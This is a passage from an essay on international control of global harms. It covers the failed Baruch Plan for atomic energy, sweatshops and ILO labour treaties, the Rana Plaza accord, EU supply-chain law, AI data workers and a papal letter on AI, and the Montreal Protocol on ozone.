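- mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- separating the kind of uranium that explodes, uranium-235, from the rest;
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
- research on atomic explosives.

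Governments and companies could do everything else, much of it under licence. They could use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually generate power from fuel that the authority leased to them. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to come from the authority's own reactors and half to be open to competition.

Ownership would make inspection much easier because the activity would be illegal for anyone but the authority, whatever its purpose. If someone else opened a uranium mine, other countries would not have to prove that the ore was going into bombs. The scheme depended on the physical fact that nobody could make an atomic explosive without uranium. If common materials such as iron or clay had also worked, there would have been too much for the authority to own.

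The consultants also planned for the possibility that a government would seize the authority's plants. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, but it could not hope to defend them against the army of the country they stood in. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other governments would have similar plants on theirs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in its chapter on seizure, estimated that the offender would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give other countries time to respond.

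That estimate relied partly on "denaturing", mixing the explosive material with a closely related form that spoils it for bombs but not for power. Within weeks, twelve project scientists, including Oppenheimer, qualified it in a statement that the Department of State (1946) issued on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They wrote that building a plant to reverse the process would take one to three years, but that nobody should count on even one year without reasonable assurance that no such plant already existed. The idea proved even weaker for plutonium. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made from plutonium of a grade that many people had thought unsuitable for weapons.

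The plan's admirers tend to overlook that, to create a balance between countries, the authority would have had to build dangerous plants in countries that had none. In 1946 another country starting from nothing would have needed several years to make a bomb. Under the plan, a country that seized a plant would have needed perhaps one. The world would have had less warning and more countries to watch. That was worth accepting only if the other countries were going to build their own plants anyway, as the consultants were sure they would.

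### Baruch's terms and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946 and opened with a warning like the scientists': "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead."

Most of the plan that Baruch (1946) presented in *The Baruch Plan* came from Lilienthal's group, but he added punishment for violations. The group had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting that it mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history. Baruch wanted the treaty to list violations and set penalties that were as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty, including one against itself. Baruch said that no country should be able to use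 its veto to protect itself after breaking this particular agreement. He reasoned that a country with secret preparations might need much less than a year to produce a bomb after seizing a plant, so there would be no time for a long debate. Delegates applauded the speech and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", Time's *International: Faces to the Sun* reported.

The order of the steps caused as much trouble. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after states had agreed on a control system, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. Before that, the authority would survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Russians had only two bargaining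 chips, information about their research and about their uranium reserves, and that his own government wanted both before deciding whether to continue negotiating.

Lilienthal's group had already made control of raw materials the authority's first job, although Zaidi and Dafoe list the early survey among Baruch's changes. The group had also left open the date for ending American bomb production, and Baruch turned that open question into a firm condition. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *you need to know about the baruch plan*, calls the American side of the bargain "a pinky promise", which is a little unfair, since a treaty would have bound the United States in law. But Baruch had also made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate could still refuse.

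Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Two UN committees would handle information exchange and compliance. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to disarm before it had any reliable way to know what the Soviet Union was building.

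The Soviet position shifted that autumn. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the government appeared to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the framework of the Security Council. The historian David Holloway describes the exchange in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's files. He cautions that Stalin's careful attention to the talks does not show that he thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

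At the end of December the commission voted ten to none for a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But only the Security Council could act on the report, and the Soviet Union had a veto there. The commission produced two more reports, told the Council in 1948 that it had reached an impasse, and suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

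### Why the negotiations failed

Judged by the six questions, atomic weapons made an unusually strong case for supranational control. The harm crossed borders, nobody doubted the evidence, and an authority could own uranium. A single government that hid a few bombs could threaten all the others after they had disarmed. Delay ruled out the remedy, because each year of production made it harder to know how much explosive a country had hidden. By 1955 the Soviet government itself acknowledged that inspectors could not be sure of finding secret stocks.

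It was less clear whether the most powerful states were themselves exposed to the threat. In 1946 American bombs already threatened Soviet cities, but no other country had a bomb to use against the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe show that most American policy makers looked about a decade ahead and expected their country to keep its lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use what it had. A joke told in wartime Washington also mocked Soviet technical ability.

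American officials also relied on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe, which their shrinking army could not have stopped. In July 1946, while the commission was discussing how to abolish atomic weapons, the United States exploded two more at Bikini Atoll.

Baruch certainly made an agreement harder to reach, and many accounts blame him and his veto clause for the plan's failure. He spent much of his effort on the clause, though it had little practical value. If a great power had broken the treaty, the only serious penalty would have been war or the threat of it, and no UN vote could have forced a great power to submit. Other governments wouldn't have needed a vote to act, either. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces the terms proposed that year, under which a grave violation might give rise to the right of self-defence. The UN Charter lets states use that right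 without first asking the Security Council.

The Soviet Union had reason to object to majority rule even if it did not intend to cheat. The United States could count on most votes in the UN in the 1940s, so an authority without a veto might have let American allies decide where the Soviet Union could build power stations. Gromyko said in 1947 that his country could not rely on the goodwill of such a majority.

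But a different voting rule would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. This recollection is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the date of Stalin's order. Stalin also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. The Carnegie Endowment describes him as already close to having a bomb when he rejected the plan, although in 1946 the first Soviet test was still about three years away.

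Distrust made all of this worse. In early 1946 a Soviet spy ring was exposed, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the agreed withdrawal date, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. But better relations would not have solved the problem of inspection, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider fundamental. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where Soviet factories and defences were, which would have helped them in a war, while inspections light enough for Stalin to tolerate could have missed a secret bomb programme. It is not obvious that any arrangement could have satisfied both governments.

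The United States and the Soviet Union both understood that an atomic war would be a catastrophe, but each thought that its own bombs, existing or planned, were its best protection against the other. Giving them up to remove the shared danger meant accepting a more immediate one, that the other side would keep or build some in secret. Sears attributes this failure, among others, to great-power rivalry. In this case, the destructive power that made the bomb frightening also made each side want one, because it was the most convincing way to deter an attack. This attachment lasted, and Lewis-Jones borrows the word "nuclearism" for a dependence that is psychological and political as well as military, in which states come to see the weapons as part of their identity.

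### Whether a better plan could have passed

Baruch could have left out the veto clause, and the United States could have offered to stop making bombs on a fixed date or paused production during the talks. The United States had very few bombs then, so it would have given up little by making these concessions, and they would have tested whether Stalin was serious. They might have made the later arms race less bitter, but it is much less likely that they would have ended both programmes.

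Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail. They think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin dying in autumn 1945 and leaving more accommodating successors, or the two countries being equally strong, which would have made a fair exchange easier to find. They admit that a single case can't prove much. Bernstein judged in 1974 that neither government was willing to take the risks that the other required, which seems to me a fair summary of the record.

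In October 1946 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and its allies should form an international government and press the Soviet Union to join, even at the risk of war. His logic is hard to fault if one holdout can defeat the whole scheme, but his plan risked another world war in order to prevent one. Zaidi and Dafoe list a successful preventive attack on the Soviet programme among the ways control might have come about. Either course would have been closer to conquest than to creating an authority that states accept.

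### The weaker bargain that followed

The institutions that governments did create required much less of the great powers. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy, and the International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957. It helps countries with civil nuclear technology and inspects their materials to check that none go into weapons, but it does not own the world's uranium mines or enrichment plants.

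The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave the agency's inspectors most of their work. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection of their civil nuclear industry. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, for which the treaty sets no date. If the agency finds a violation, it can report it to the Security Council, where the same five countries hold the vetoes that Baruch wanted to set aside.

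The superpowers accepted the bargain because it let them keep their own weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI policy, reports one explanation of why this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed: by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other, so neither feared that a treaty would lock in the other's lead, and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further. Countries without the bomb had other reasons to join. Many worried more about a neighbour's bomb than about an American or Soviet one, and some, such as West Germany and Japan, already had American protection.

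This is a limited and unequal form of supranational control. States consent to it and can leave with three months' notice. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built their own weapons. The inspections have also failed in a way that Lilienthal's group would have recognised. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret programme, partly at a site the agency had visited regularly to check declared material. Governments responded with a stronger inspection agreement in 1997, but joining it is voluntary.

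Yet fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since American guarantees and the cost of a bomb programme also discouraged countries from building one. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, the other members kept to the treaty. They could do so because one more small arsenal made the world more dangerous but didn't make their own restraint pointless. Partial success in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has therefore been worthwhile, whereas abolishing them would require every nuclear power to trust that no other had kept a few.

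## Sweatshops and why grave harm is rarely treated as an emergency

Work kills about 2.93 million people a year, according to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that draws up labour treaties. Disease causes 2.6 million of these deaths and accidents cause the rest (Yumul, 2023, *ILO: Work-related factors kill nearly 3 million a year*). The total is about 8,000 deaths a day, roughly as many as terrorists caused in the whole of 2023. Yet governments leave the problem mostly to labour ministries, while they still regard nuclear weapons, which have killed nobody in war since 1945, as a danger to humanity.

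A newer ILO estimate covers only deaths linked to long hours, job strain, insecurity, harassment and poor reward for effort. It puts them at about 840,000 a year, through heart disease and mental disorders, including suicide (UN News, 2026). The researchers combined data on how common each risk is with medical evidence of how much it raises the chance of illness, then applied the result to the world's death statistics. The method is standard, but it cannot identify the individuals who died because of their work.

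Most of these people did not work in sweatshops, which are the best-known part of the problem. A sweatshop is a workplace that combines low pay, long hours and dangerous conditions, often in breach of local law. One in three fatal injuries at work happens to a farm worker, according to Daily FT's *Nearly 3 million people die of work-related accidents and diseases*. Asia and the Pacific have 63% of all work-related deaths, mainly because so much of the world's workforce lives there.

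Forced labour is also very common. Of the people counted in UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022), about 28 million are in forced labour and about 22 million are in forced marriages. The ILO later estimated that private exploiters make $236 billion a year from forced labour. CTV News reported that nearly three-quarters of that comes from sexual exploitation, which accounts for just over a quarter of the victims. The profit estimate leaves out nearly 4 million people whose own governments force them to work. Those governments would have to sign and enforce any treaty against the abuse they are committing.

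### Why large numbers are not enough

These harms happen slowly and in many places at once. The literary scholar Rob Nixon called such damage "slow violence" in a 2011 book, mainly about pollution and the aftermath of war. He argued that people hardly recognise it as violence because it is gradual and mostly out of sight. Journalists and political campaigners favour events with a date and a place, so people who want action on a slow harm first have to make it visible.

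Turkish factories, for example, used to blast jeans with sand to make them look worn, and the dust gave many young workers silicosis, an incurable lung disease. Some fell ill only after they had left the job and gone home to their villages. Doctors took years to connect the cases, whereas an explosion that killed the same number of men would have made the news that evening.

A harm that develops slowly can still be an emergency if waiting makes it impossible to fix. With sweatshops, more people die each year that action is delayed, but the remedy stays available, since a government that fails to inspect its factories this year can still do so later.

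The people who could act are also mostly safe from the danger. A locked fire exit in Dhaka can't hurt a shopper or a minister in Berlin. Clothing buyers were not always so safe. During a smallpox epidemic in Chicago in 1894, many garment workers sewed at home in crowded tenements, some with sick children in the same room. Florence Kelley, the chief factory inspector of Illinois, published a report on the infected workshops and warned that their clothes were on the way to customers. This gave middle-class buyers who had ignored the workers' wages a personal reason to care about conditions in the workers' homes. Campaigners today can rarely argue that the conditions in which clothes are made endanger the people who buy them.

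Each government can also remedy most of the harm at home. Britain passed effective factory laws in the nineteenth century without waiting for France, whereas no American law could have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb. A poor country may have too few inspectors, and its factory owners may sit in parliament, as many do in Bangladesh. Those are reasons to help or press its government, but they don't show that only a supranational authority could protect its workers.

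It is also hard to say who is to blame. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young used the clothing trade as her main example of structural injustice, meaning harm that arises when many people pursue their own aims within accepted rules. Shoppers want cheap shirts, brands want to keep their customers, and factory owners have to meet low prices and short deadlines or lose orders. Each of them can point to pressure from someone else. Young thought courts should punish owners who break the law, but she argued that this would leave the pressures in place, so everyone who takes part in the system shares a responsibility to change it. More of that responsibility falls on those with more power or more to gain from the injustice.

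Young's account is persuasive, but a responsibility that millions of people share is a poor basis for declaring an emergency, because a minister who declares one usually names an enemy or at least a culprit.

Inspectors can visit factories and count fire exits, and customs officers can stop shipments. A garment factory is much easier to inspect than a uranium plant, because inspectors don't have to judge whether the owner has a hidden purpose for the product. So one common explanation for why a grave harm isn't treated as an emergency, that there is little to control, doesn't apply to sweatshops.

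### The dispute over whether sweatshops are bad for workers

Unlike smallpox, sweatshops have respectable economists who defend them, or at least the jobs in them. In a 1997 essay for *Slate*, *In Praise of Cheap Labor*, Paul Krugman pointed to families in Manila who lived on a rubbish dump and picked through it for scrap because it paid better than their other options. A factory wage that shocks an American can be a large improvement for them. As more factories open and compete for workers, wages rise, much as they did in South Korea and Taiwan.

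Attempts to end bad jobs quickly have sometimes hurt the people in them. In the early 1990s the US Congress considered a bill to ban imports made by children. It never became law, but factory owners in Bangladesh feared it and dismissed tens of thousands of children. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, later reported that some of them had gone into more dangerous work, such as crushing stone, and into prostitution. In 1995 the owners' association, the ILO and UNICEF agreed to a slower plan that moved children from factories to schools and paid their families a small stipend.

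The defence is weaker than it sounds in two respects, the first of which concerns pay. In an experiment with five firms in Ethiopia, Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon randomly offered some applicants a factory job, others $300 with business training, and a third group neither. After a year, the people offered jobs earned about as much as those who got nothing, because the factories' longer hours came with lower hourly pay. Most had quit. Serious health problems rose by about one percentage point for every month of factory work. The money and training raised earnings by about a third, although after five years the differences between the groups had almost disappeared. This was one country at an early stage of industrialisation, and Bangladesh may well be different, but the study shows that a factory job is not always the best offer available to poor people.

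The defence also shows only that a job is better than no job, not that a job behind a locked fire door is better than the same job with the door open. Some economists reply that safety costs money, which workers may prefer to receive as wages. That is a fair point about expensive improvements if workers know the risks and can bargain over them, but many can do neither. In the 1990s, activists campaigned against factories in Indonesia that supplied Nike and other brands. Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that wages in the targeted plants rose sharply without a significant fall in employment, although profits fell and some smaller plants became more likely to close.

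So the case for improving sweatshops is much stronger than the case for closing them. This helps explain why emergency framing fits them badly. An emergency normally calls for stopping the harmful activity at once, but closing sweatshops suddenly could leave the workers worse off, whereas abolishing a stockpile of bombs would cost almost nobody their livelihood.

### The race to the bottom

The best argument for international action is that governments compete for business. This can lead to a race to the bottom, in which states or firms lower their standards for fear of losing business to competitors with lower ones. Suppose a shirt costs $5 at the factory gate and a rule requiring safer buildings would add 10 cents. Shoppers who pay $25 would barely notice, but a buyer ordering a million shirts would save $100,000 by moving to a country without the rule. Ten countries competing for the order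 may each want safer factories but be afraid to go first. If they all adopt the rule together, none gains an advantage over the others.

The ILO's founders wrote this reasoning into its constitution, which describes any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions as an obstacle to others that want to improve their own. The extent of this racing is harder to measure. Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati studied 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when labour rights weakened in some countries, they tended to weaken in competing ones too, more through poor enforcement than through changes in the law. Layna Mosley and Saika Uno found that developing countries that traded more tended to have weaker labour rights, while those with more foreign investment tended to have stronger ones. Competition seems to pull standards down, but other forces can outweigh it.

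Turkey's 2009 ban on sandblasting denim protected Turkish workers, even though some of the work moved to countries that still allowed it, including Bangladesh. In the invented example, a country that refuses to adopt the safety rule may win orders, but it cannot make factories in the other nine collapse. The nine can also charge a 10-cent duty on its shirts or refuse to buy them. The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, and since 2022 it has presumed that anything from the Chinese region of Xinjiang falls under the ban unless the importer proves otherwise.

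This kind of competition therefore calls for common standards, with some pressure on countries that undercut them. It doesn't require an authority that can override governments at short notice. The standards have to be modest. A single world minimum wage would take away poor countries' main advantage in trade, but a rule against locking workers in would not.

### Labour as a threat to peace in 1919

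Governments once treated bad working conditions as a danger to world peace. The Bolsheviks had taken power in Russia in 1917, and in early 1919, while the victors of the First World War negotiated in Paris, revolutionaries fought troops in Berlin and communists took power in Hungary. General strikes shut down Seattle and Belfast. The peace conference appointed a commission on labour under Samuel Gompers, the head of the American Federation of Labor, and its work became part of the Treaty of Versailles. The treaty's signatories warned that injustice to workers produced "unrest so great that the peace and harmony of the world are imperilled".

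This is a clear case of emergency framing. The ministers in Paris took it seriously because they had a great deal to fear from a revolution, though little from a dangerous cotton mill. Many also sincerely wanted reform. Factory reformers had campaigned for international labour laws for decades, and unions expected something in return for their members' sacrifices in the war. Fear of revolution made governments more willing to accept an existing proposal.

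They accepted far less than supranational control. Each member of the new ILO would send four delegates, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and the delegates could adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote. The Italian and French delegations wanted these treaties to bind every member, with a right of appeal to the League of Nations. Other governments refused, and the Americans argued that their federal constitution would not allow it. Under the final terms, each government only had to submit a new treaty to its parliament or other competent authority, which could reject it. The ILO's original constitution allowed economic measures against a state that broke a treaty it had ratified, but members never used them and removed the clause in 1946.

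The first ILO treaty, adopted in Washington in 1919, limited work in industry to eight hours a day and forty-eight a week. Britain never ratified it. France and Italy ratified on condition that certain competitors did too, as one would expect if they feared a race to the bottom. The US Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not join the ILO until 1934.

The ILO, created in the emergency of 1919, has outlasted both the revolutionary scare and the League. It now has 187 member states and has adopted more than 190 treaties, which have shaped labour law in much of the world. But governments kept the right to refuse what it proposes, and it has few means of forcing them to comply. It first used its strongest remaining power in 2000, when it asked members to review their relations with Myanmar because of forced labour there.

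### The failure to add labour standards to trade rules

Unlike the ILO, the World Trade Organization could authorise countries to retaliate with tariffs against a country that broke its rules. In the 1990s the United States, France and several other rich countries, along with many unions, wanted it to take up basic labour rights such as freedom from forced labour and the right to form a union. Their proposal became known as the "social clause".

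Developing countries defeated the clause at the organisation's first ministerial conference, in Singapore in December 1996. India, Malaysia and others argued that rich countries would use it to keep out cheap goods. They had good reason to be suspicious, because rich countries still used quotas to limit clothing imports from poor ones, and clothing unions that had lobbied for those quotas were among the clause's supporters. Feelings were so strong that the organisers withdrew an invitation for the head of the ILO to speak.

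In their declaration, the ministers supported basic labour standards and said that the ILO was the right body to deal with them. They rejected using labour standards for protectionism and said that nobody should question the comparative advantage of low-wage countries. In practice this left labour rights with an organisation that could not impose trade penalties. When President Clinton suggested at the 1999 meeting in Seattle that sanctions might eventually follow, developing countries were furious, and his remark contributed to the collapse of the talks.

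Supporters of the clause argued, with reason, that a right is easy to ignore if violating it carries no penalty. But they were asking poor countries to give rich ones a new way to penalize them, in return for a promise not to misuse it. The United States was an especially awkward advocate, since it has still ratified only two of the ten treaties that the ILO calls fundamental. Neither side could claim that disaster would follow if the talks failed, so opponents could refuse without seeming reckless.

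Governments have since linked trade and labour in smaller agreements. The 2020 treaty between the United States, Mexico and Canada lets the United States suspend tariff benefits for goods from an individual Mexican factory that denies its workers the right to organise. Mexico accepted this to keep its access to the American market, a much larger benefit than most countries could expect from a global clause.

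### Rana Plaza and the agreement that followed

On 24 April 2013 an eight-storey building called Rana Plaza collapsed near Dhaka, Bangladesh, killing 1,134 people. It housed several factories that sewed clothes for Western brands, and its owner had added floors without a proper permit. Cracks had appeared the day before. A bank on a lower floor sent its staff home, but factory managers ordered the garment workers back, and survivors said some managers threatened to withhold their pay. The argument that workers freely accept the risks of such jobs does not apply to people who saw the cracks and went in under that threat.

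Within three weeks, large clothing companies began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined. The five-year agreement had unusually strong terms:

- Independent engineers would inspect every factory that supplied the companies, and the Accord would publish their reports.
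- Companies had to make sure that suppliers could afford the repairs, through loans, better prices or other means.
- If a supplier refused to make repairs, every company in the Accord had to stop buying from it.
- Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe.
- Unions could take a company to arbitration and then ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

The engineers inspected about 1,100 factories by September 2014 and found hazards in every one, reporting more than 80,000 safety problems in total. According to the Accord, suppliers had corrected more than 90% of the problems found in the first inspections by 2019. Well over a hundred factories lost their right to supply the brands for failing to cooperate. The unions also used the arbitration clause to bring two cases against brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, and one company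 agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly towards repairs.

The Accord's own figures count repairs rather than lives, so outside evidence is useful. Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath used Bangladeshi labour surveys to compare garment workers with other factory workers, and found that conditions in the garment industry improved substantially after the collapse. They studied all the reforms of those years together, so they could not isolate the Accord's effect. Laura Boudreau tested a single reform in factories that supplied a rival group of mostly American companies. The group pressed a randomly chosen set of these factories to obey a law requiring joint safety committees of workers and managers. Compliance rose and safety improved a little, with no sign of harm to wages or jobs.

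The Accord covered only about half of the industry, roughly 2 million workers. It did not originally cover boilers, and in 2017 a boiler explosion killed thirteen people at a factory it had inspected. It also did little about wages. The labour scholar Mark Anner found that the price American importers paid for Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by about 13% in the five years after the collapse, so factories had to pay for safer buildings while receiving less for their goods.

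A council of brands, unions and factory owners took over the inspections in Bangladesh in 2020. Some unions worried about giving owners partial control over the inspectors. In 2021, companies and unions signed a successor agreement, the International Accord, which kept the legally binding commitments. They later extended it to Pakistan and renewed it in 2023.

The Rana Plaza collapse briefly led people to treat a chronic harm as an emergency. Photographers found brand labels in the rubble, and companies that had little to fear from a labour ministry now faced angry customers. Unions had already drafted an agreement similar to the one that followed, after earlier factory fires, but only two companies had signed it by the end of 2012. As in 1919, a shock persuaded reluctant people to accept a plan that others had already prepared. This time the result was binding, but only on companies, and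 it gave nobody new authority over governments. It covered the kind of danger that had just killed people and left pay and most other complaints to ordinary politics.

### The European law on supply chains

Some European governments then wrote such duties into law. In 2017, partly in response to Rana Plaza, France passed a law that requires its largest companies to look for serious abuses among their suppliers and try to prevent them. Germany followed in 2021, and the European Union adopted a directive with the same purpose in 2024. The directive applied to companies with more than 1,000 employees and worldwide sales above €450 million, and to foreign companies with sales that large inside the EU. National regulators could fine offenders, the maximum fine had to be at least 5% of worldwide sales, and victims could sue for damages.

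The directive imposed supranational control without an emergency. It bound Germany even though Germany had abstained in the final vote. It was also a response to the race to the bottom, because a company could no longer gain an advantage over European rivals by ignoring abuses that they had to address.

The EU weakened the directive before any company had to comply with it. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed cuts, arguing that European firms carried too many burdens that their American and Chinese competitors did not. Governments postponed the law, then agreed on cuts with the European Parliament in December 2025 and adopted them early in 2026. The law now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and sales above €1.5 billion, which excludes most of the companies the original law covered. It no longer includes an EU-wide right to sue, the maximum fine is 3% of sales,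 and companies have until July 2029 to comply. Qatar, which supplies some of Europe's gas, had threatened to stop deliveries if European countries penalised it under the law.

The weaker version is still binding and covers many of the companies with the longest supply chains. But competition, which had justified a common European standard, also gave governments a reason to cut it, because the standard stopped at Europe's borders and European firms compete with companies outside them. Voters had no recent disaster in mind that might have made the cuts embarrassing.

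### Data workers and the papal letter on AI

AI companies also have supply chains, in which people label images, rate a model's answers and sort through violent or sexual material so that a system can learn to recognise it. In January 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had done this for OpenAI through the outsourcing firm Sama, for $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax. They read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, and some said the work had left them traumatised. Under its contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, which also had to cover Sama's other costs.

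The old defence of sweatshops applies here too, since the pay was not unusual for Nairobi, where the legal minimum for a receptionist was $1.52 an hour. But that doesn't justify inadequate psychological help, when adequate help would have been cheap compared with training an AI system. Data work is also much easier to move than a garment factory. In 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, stopped operating in Kenya, and workers there lost their accounts at short notice. A government that wants to protect such workers has to consider how quickly their jobs could move to another country.

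In June 2026 the ILO adopted its first treaty on work arranged through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) called it a major step for millions of workers. The treaty covers online work as well as jobs such as food delivery, and WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* lists AI data annotation among the kinds of work it concerns. Platforms must tell workers when automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. If such a system closes a worker's account, the worker can ask for a review, which must include appropriate human involvement.

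De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, praises the treaty mainly because it includes self-employed workers, whom labour treaties have often neglected. He interprets the treaty's right to leave dangerous work as protecting online workers from continued exposure to harmful content. De Stefano helped the workers' side during the negotiations and wrote a draft treaty for the international union movement, so he is well informed but not neutral. He acknowledges that the final text contains significant compromises.

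Some of those compromises matter a great deal for data workers. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) guarantees the minimum wage only to platform workers who are employees. For the self-employed, governments need only "give consideration" to something similar. The law of the country where the work takes place should "preferably" apply, but national law or another agreement can provide otherwise. A government can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if it faces special problems and explains its reasons. People employed by an ordinary outsourcing firm, as the Kenyans at Sama were, may fall outside the definition of platform work.

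The treaty takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot bind anyone before June 2027. Even then, a platform could still recruit in countries that have not ratified it. The large majority in Geneva shows broad agreement on the principle, but voting for a treaty requires far less of a government than ratifying and enforcing it.

Pope Leo XIV has placed AI in the same tradition of concern for workers. Soon after his election in May 2025, he said he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose letter *Rerum Novarum* (1891) responded to the industrial revolution. The letter defended private property and rejected socialism, but also said that a wage must be enough to support a worker and that workers may form associations. In 1893, a generation before the ILO existed, Leo XIII described the race to the bottom in a letter to the Swiss politician Caspar Decurtins, arguing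 that national laws would protect workers very imperfectly because goods from different countries compete in the same market.

Leo XIV signed his letter on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The letter's stated subject is "safeguarding the human person", which is much broader than human survival. Catholic World News reported that in October he told a group of AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI were already known and that the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. His predecessor, Francis, had asked governments in December 2023 for a binding international treaty on AI.

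A case for international rules based on work and dignity has some advantages over one based on extinction. It doesn't depend on a disputed forecast, and it would still apply if AI turned out not to threaten anyone's survival. It also gives a frightened government no excuse to suspend ordinary rights, although Thiel still accused the pope of helping China. But governments have heard the argument from dignity since 1891, and they have mostly responded with treaties that each is free not to ratify.

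## The ozone layer and the climate, two global threats with different outcomes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, spread around the whole planet within a year or two of leaking. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases warm the climate. Scientists identified both dangers long before most people could notice any harm. In 1987 governments agreed to binding limits on CFCs, which they later tightened until production almost stopped. Governments have never agreed to anything comparable for carbon dioxide, although far more people have called climate change an emergency.

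### From a prediction to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out how CFCs could destroy ozone. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards for years until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. A thinner ozone layer would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

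The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. Most of Europe did much less. Then in 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% in roughly a decade, a loss that no model had predicted.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Rich countries promised to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and poorer countries got ten more years.

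When governments signed the treaty in Montreal, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole, and research aircraft were still flying into it to find out. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates deliberately kept the hole out of their discussions. These facts don't quite fit the many accounts that treat the hole as the emergency that produced the treaty. The hole surely worried the delegates, but its clearest effect was to tighten the treaty after it was signed. The proof that CFCs caused it came over the following months, and in 1990 governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out, which they later brought forward to 1996 for rich countries.

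### How the Montreal Protocol binds its members

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries not to join. Article 4 required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members, then to stop exporting CFCs to them, and later to stop importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. South Korea, for example, exported such products and stood to lose many of its customers. The economist Scott Barrett regards this threat as the main reason the treaty held together. Members rarely had to carry it out because almost every country joined. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

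Members can also tighten the limits on a chemical without every government's consent or any parliament's ratification. Article 2 of the treaty, reproduced by Japan's economy ministry, METI, requires members to seek consensus on such an "adjustment" but allows a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The decision then binds every member, including any that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members are notified, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

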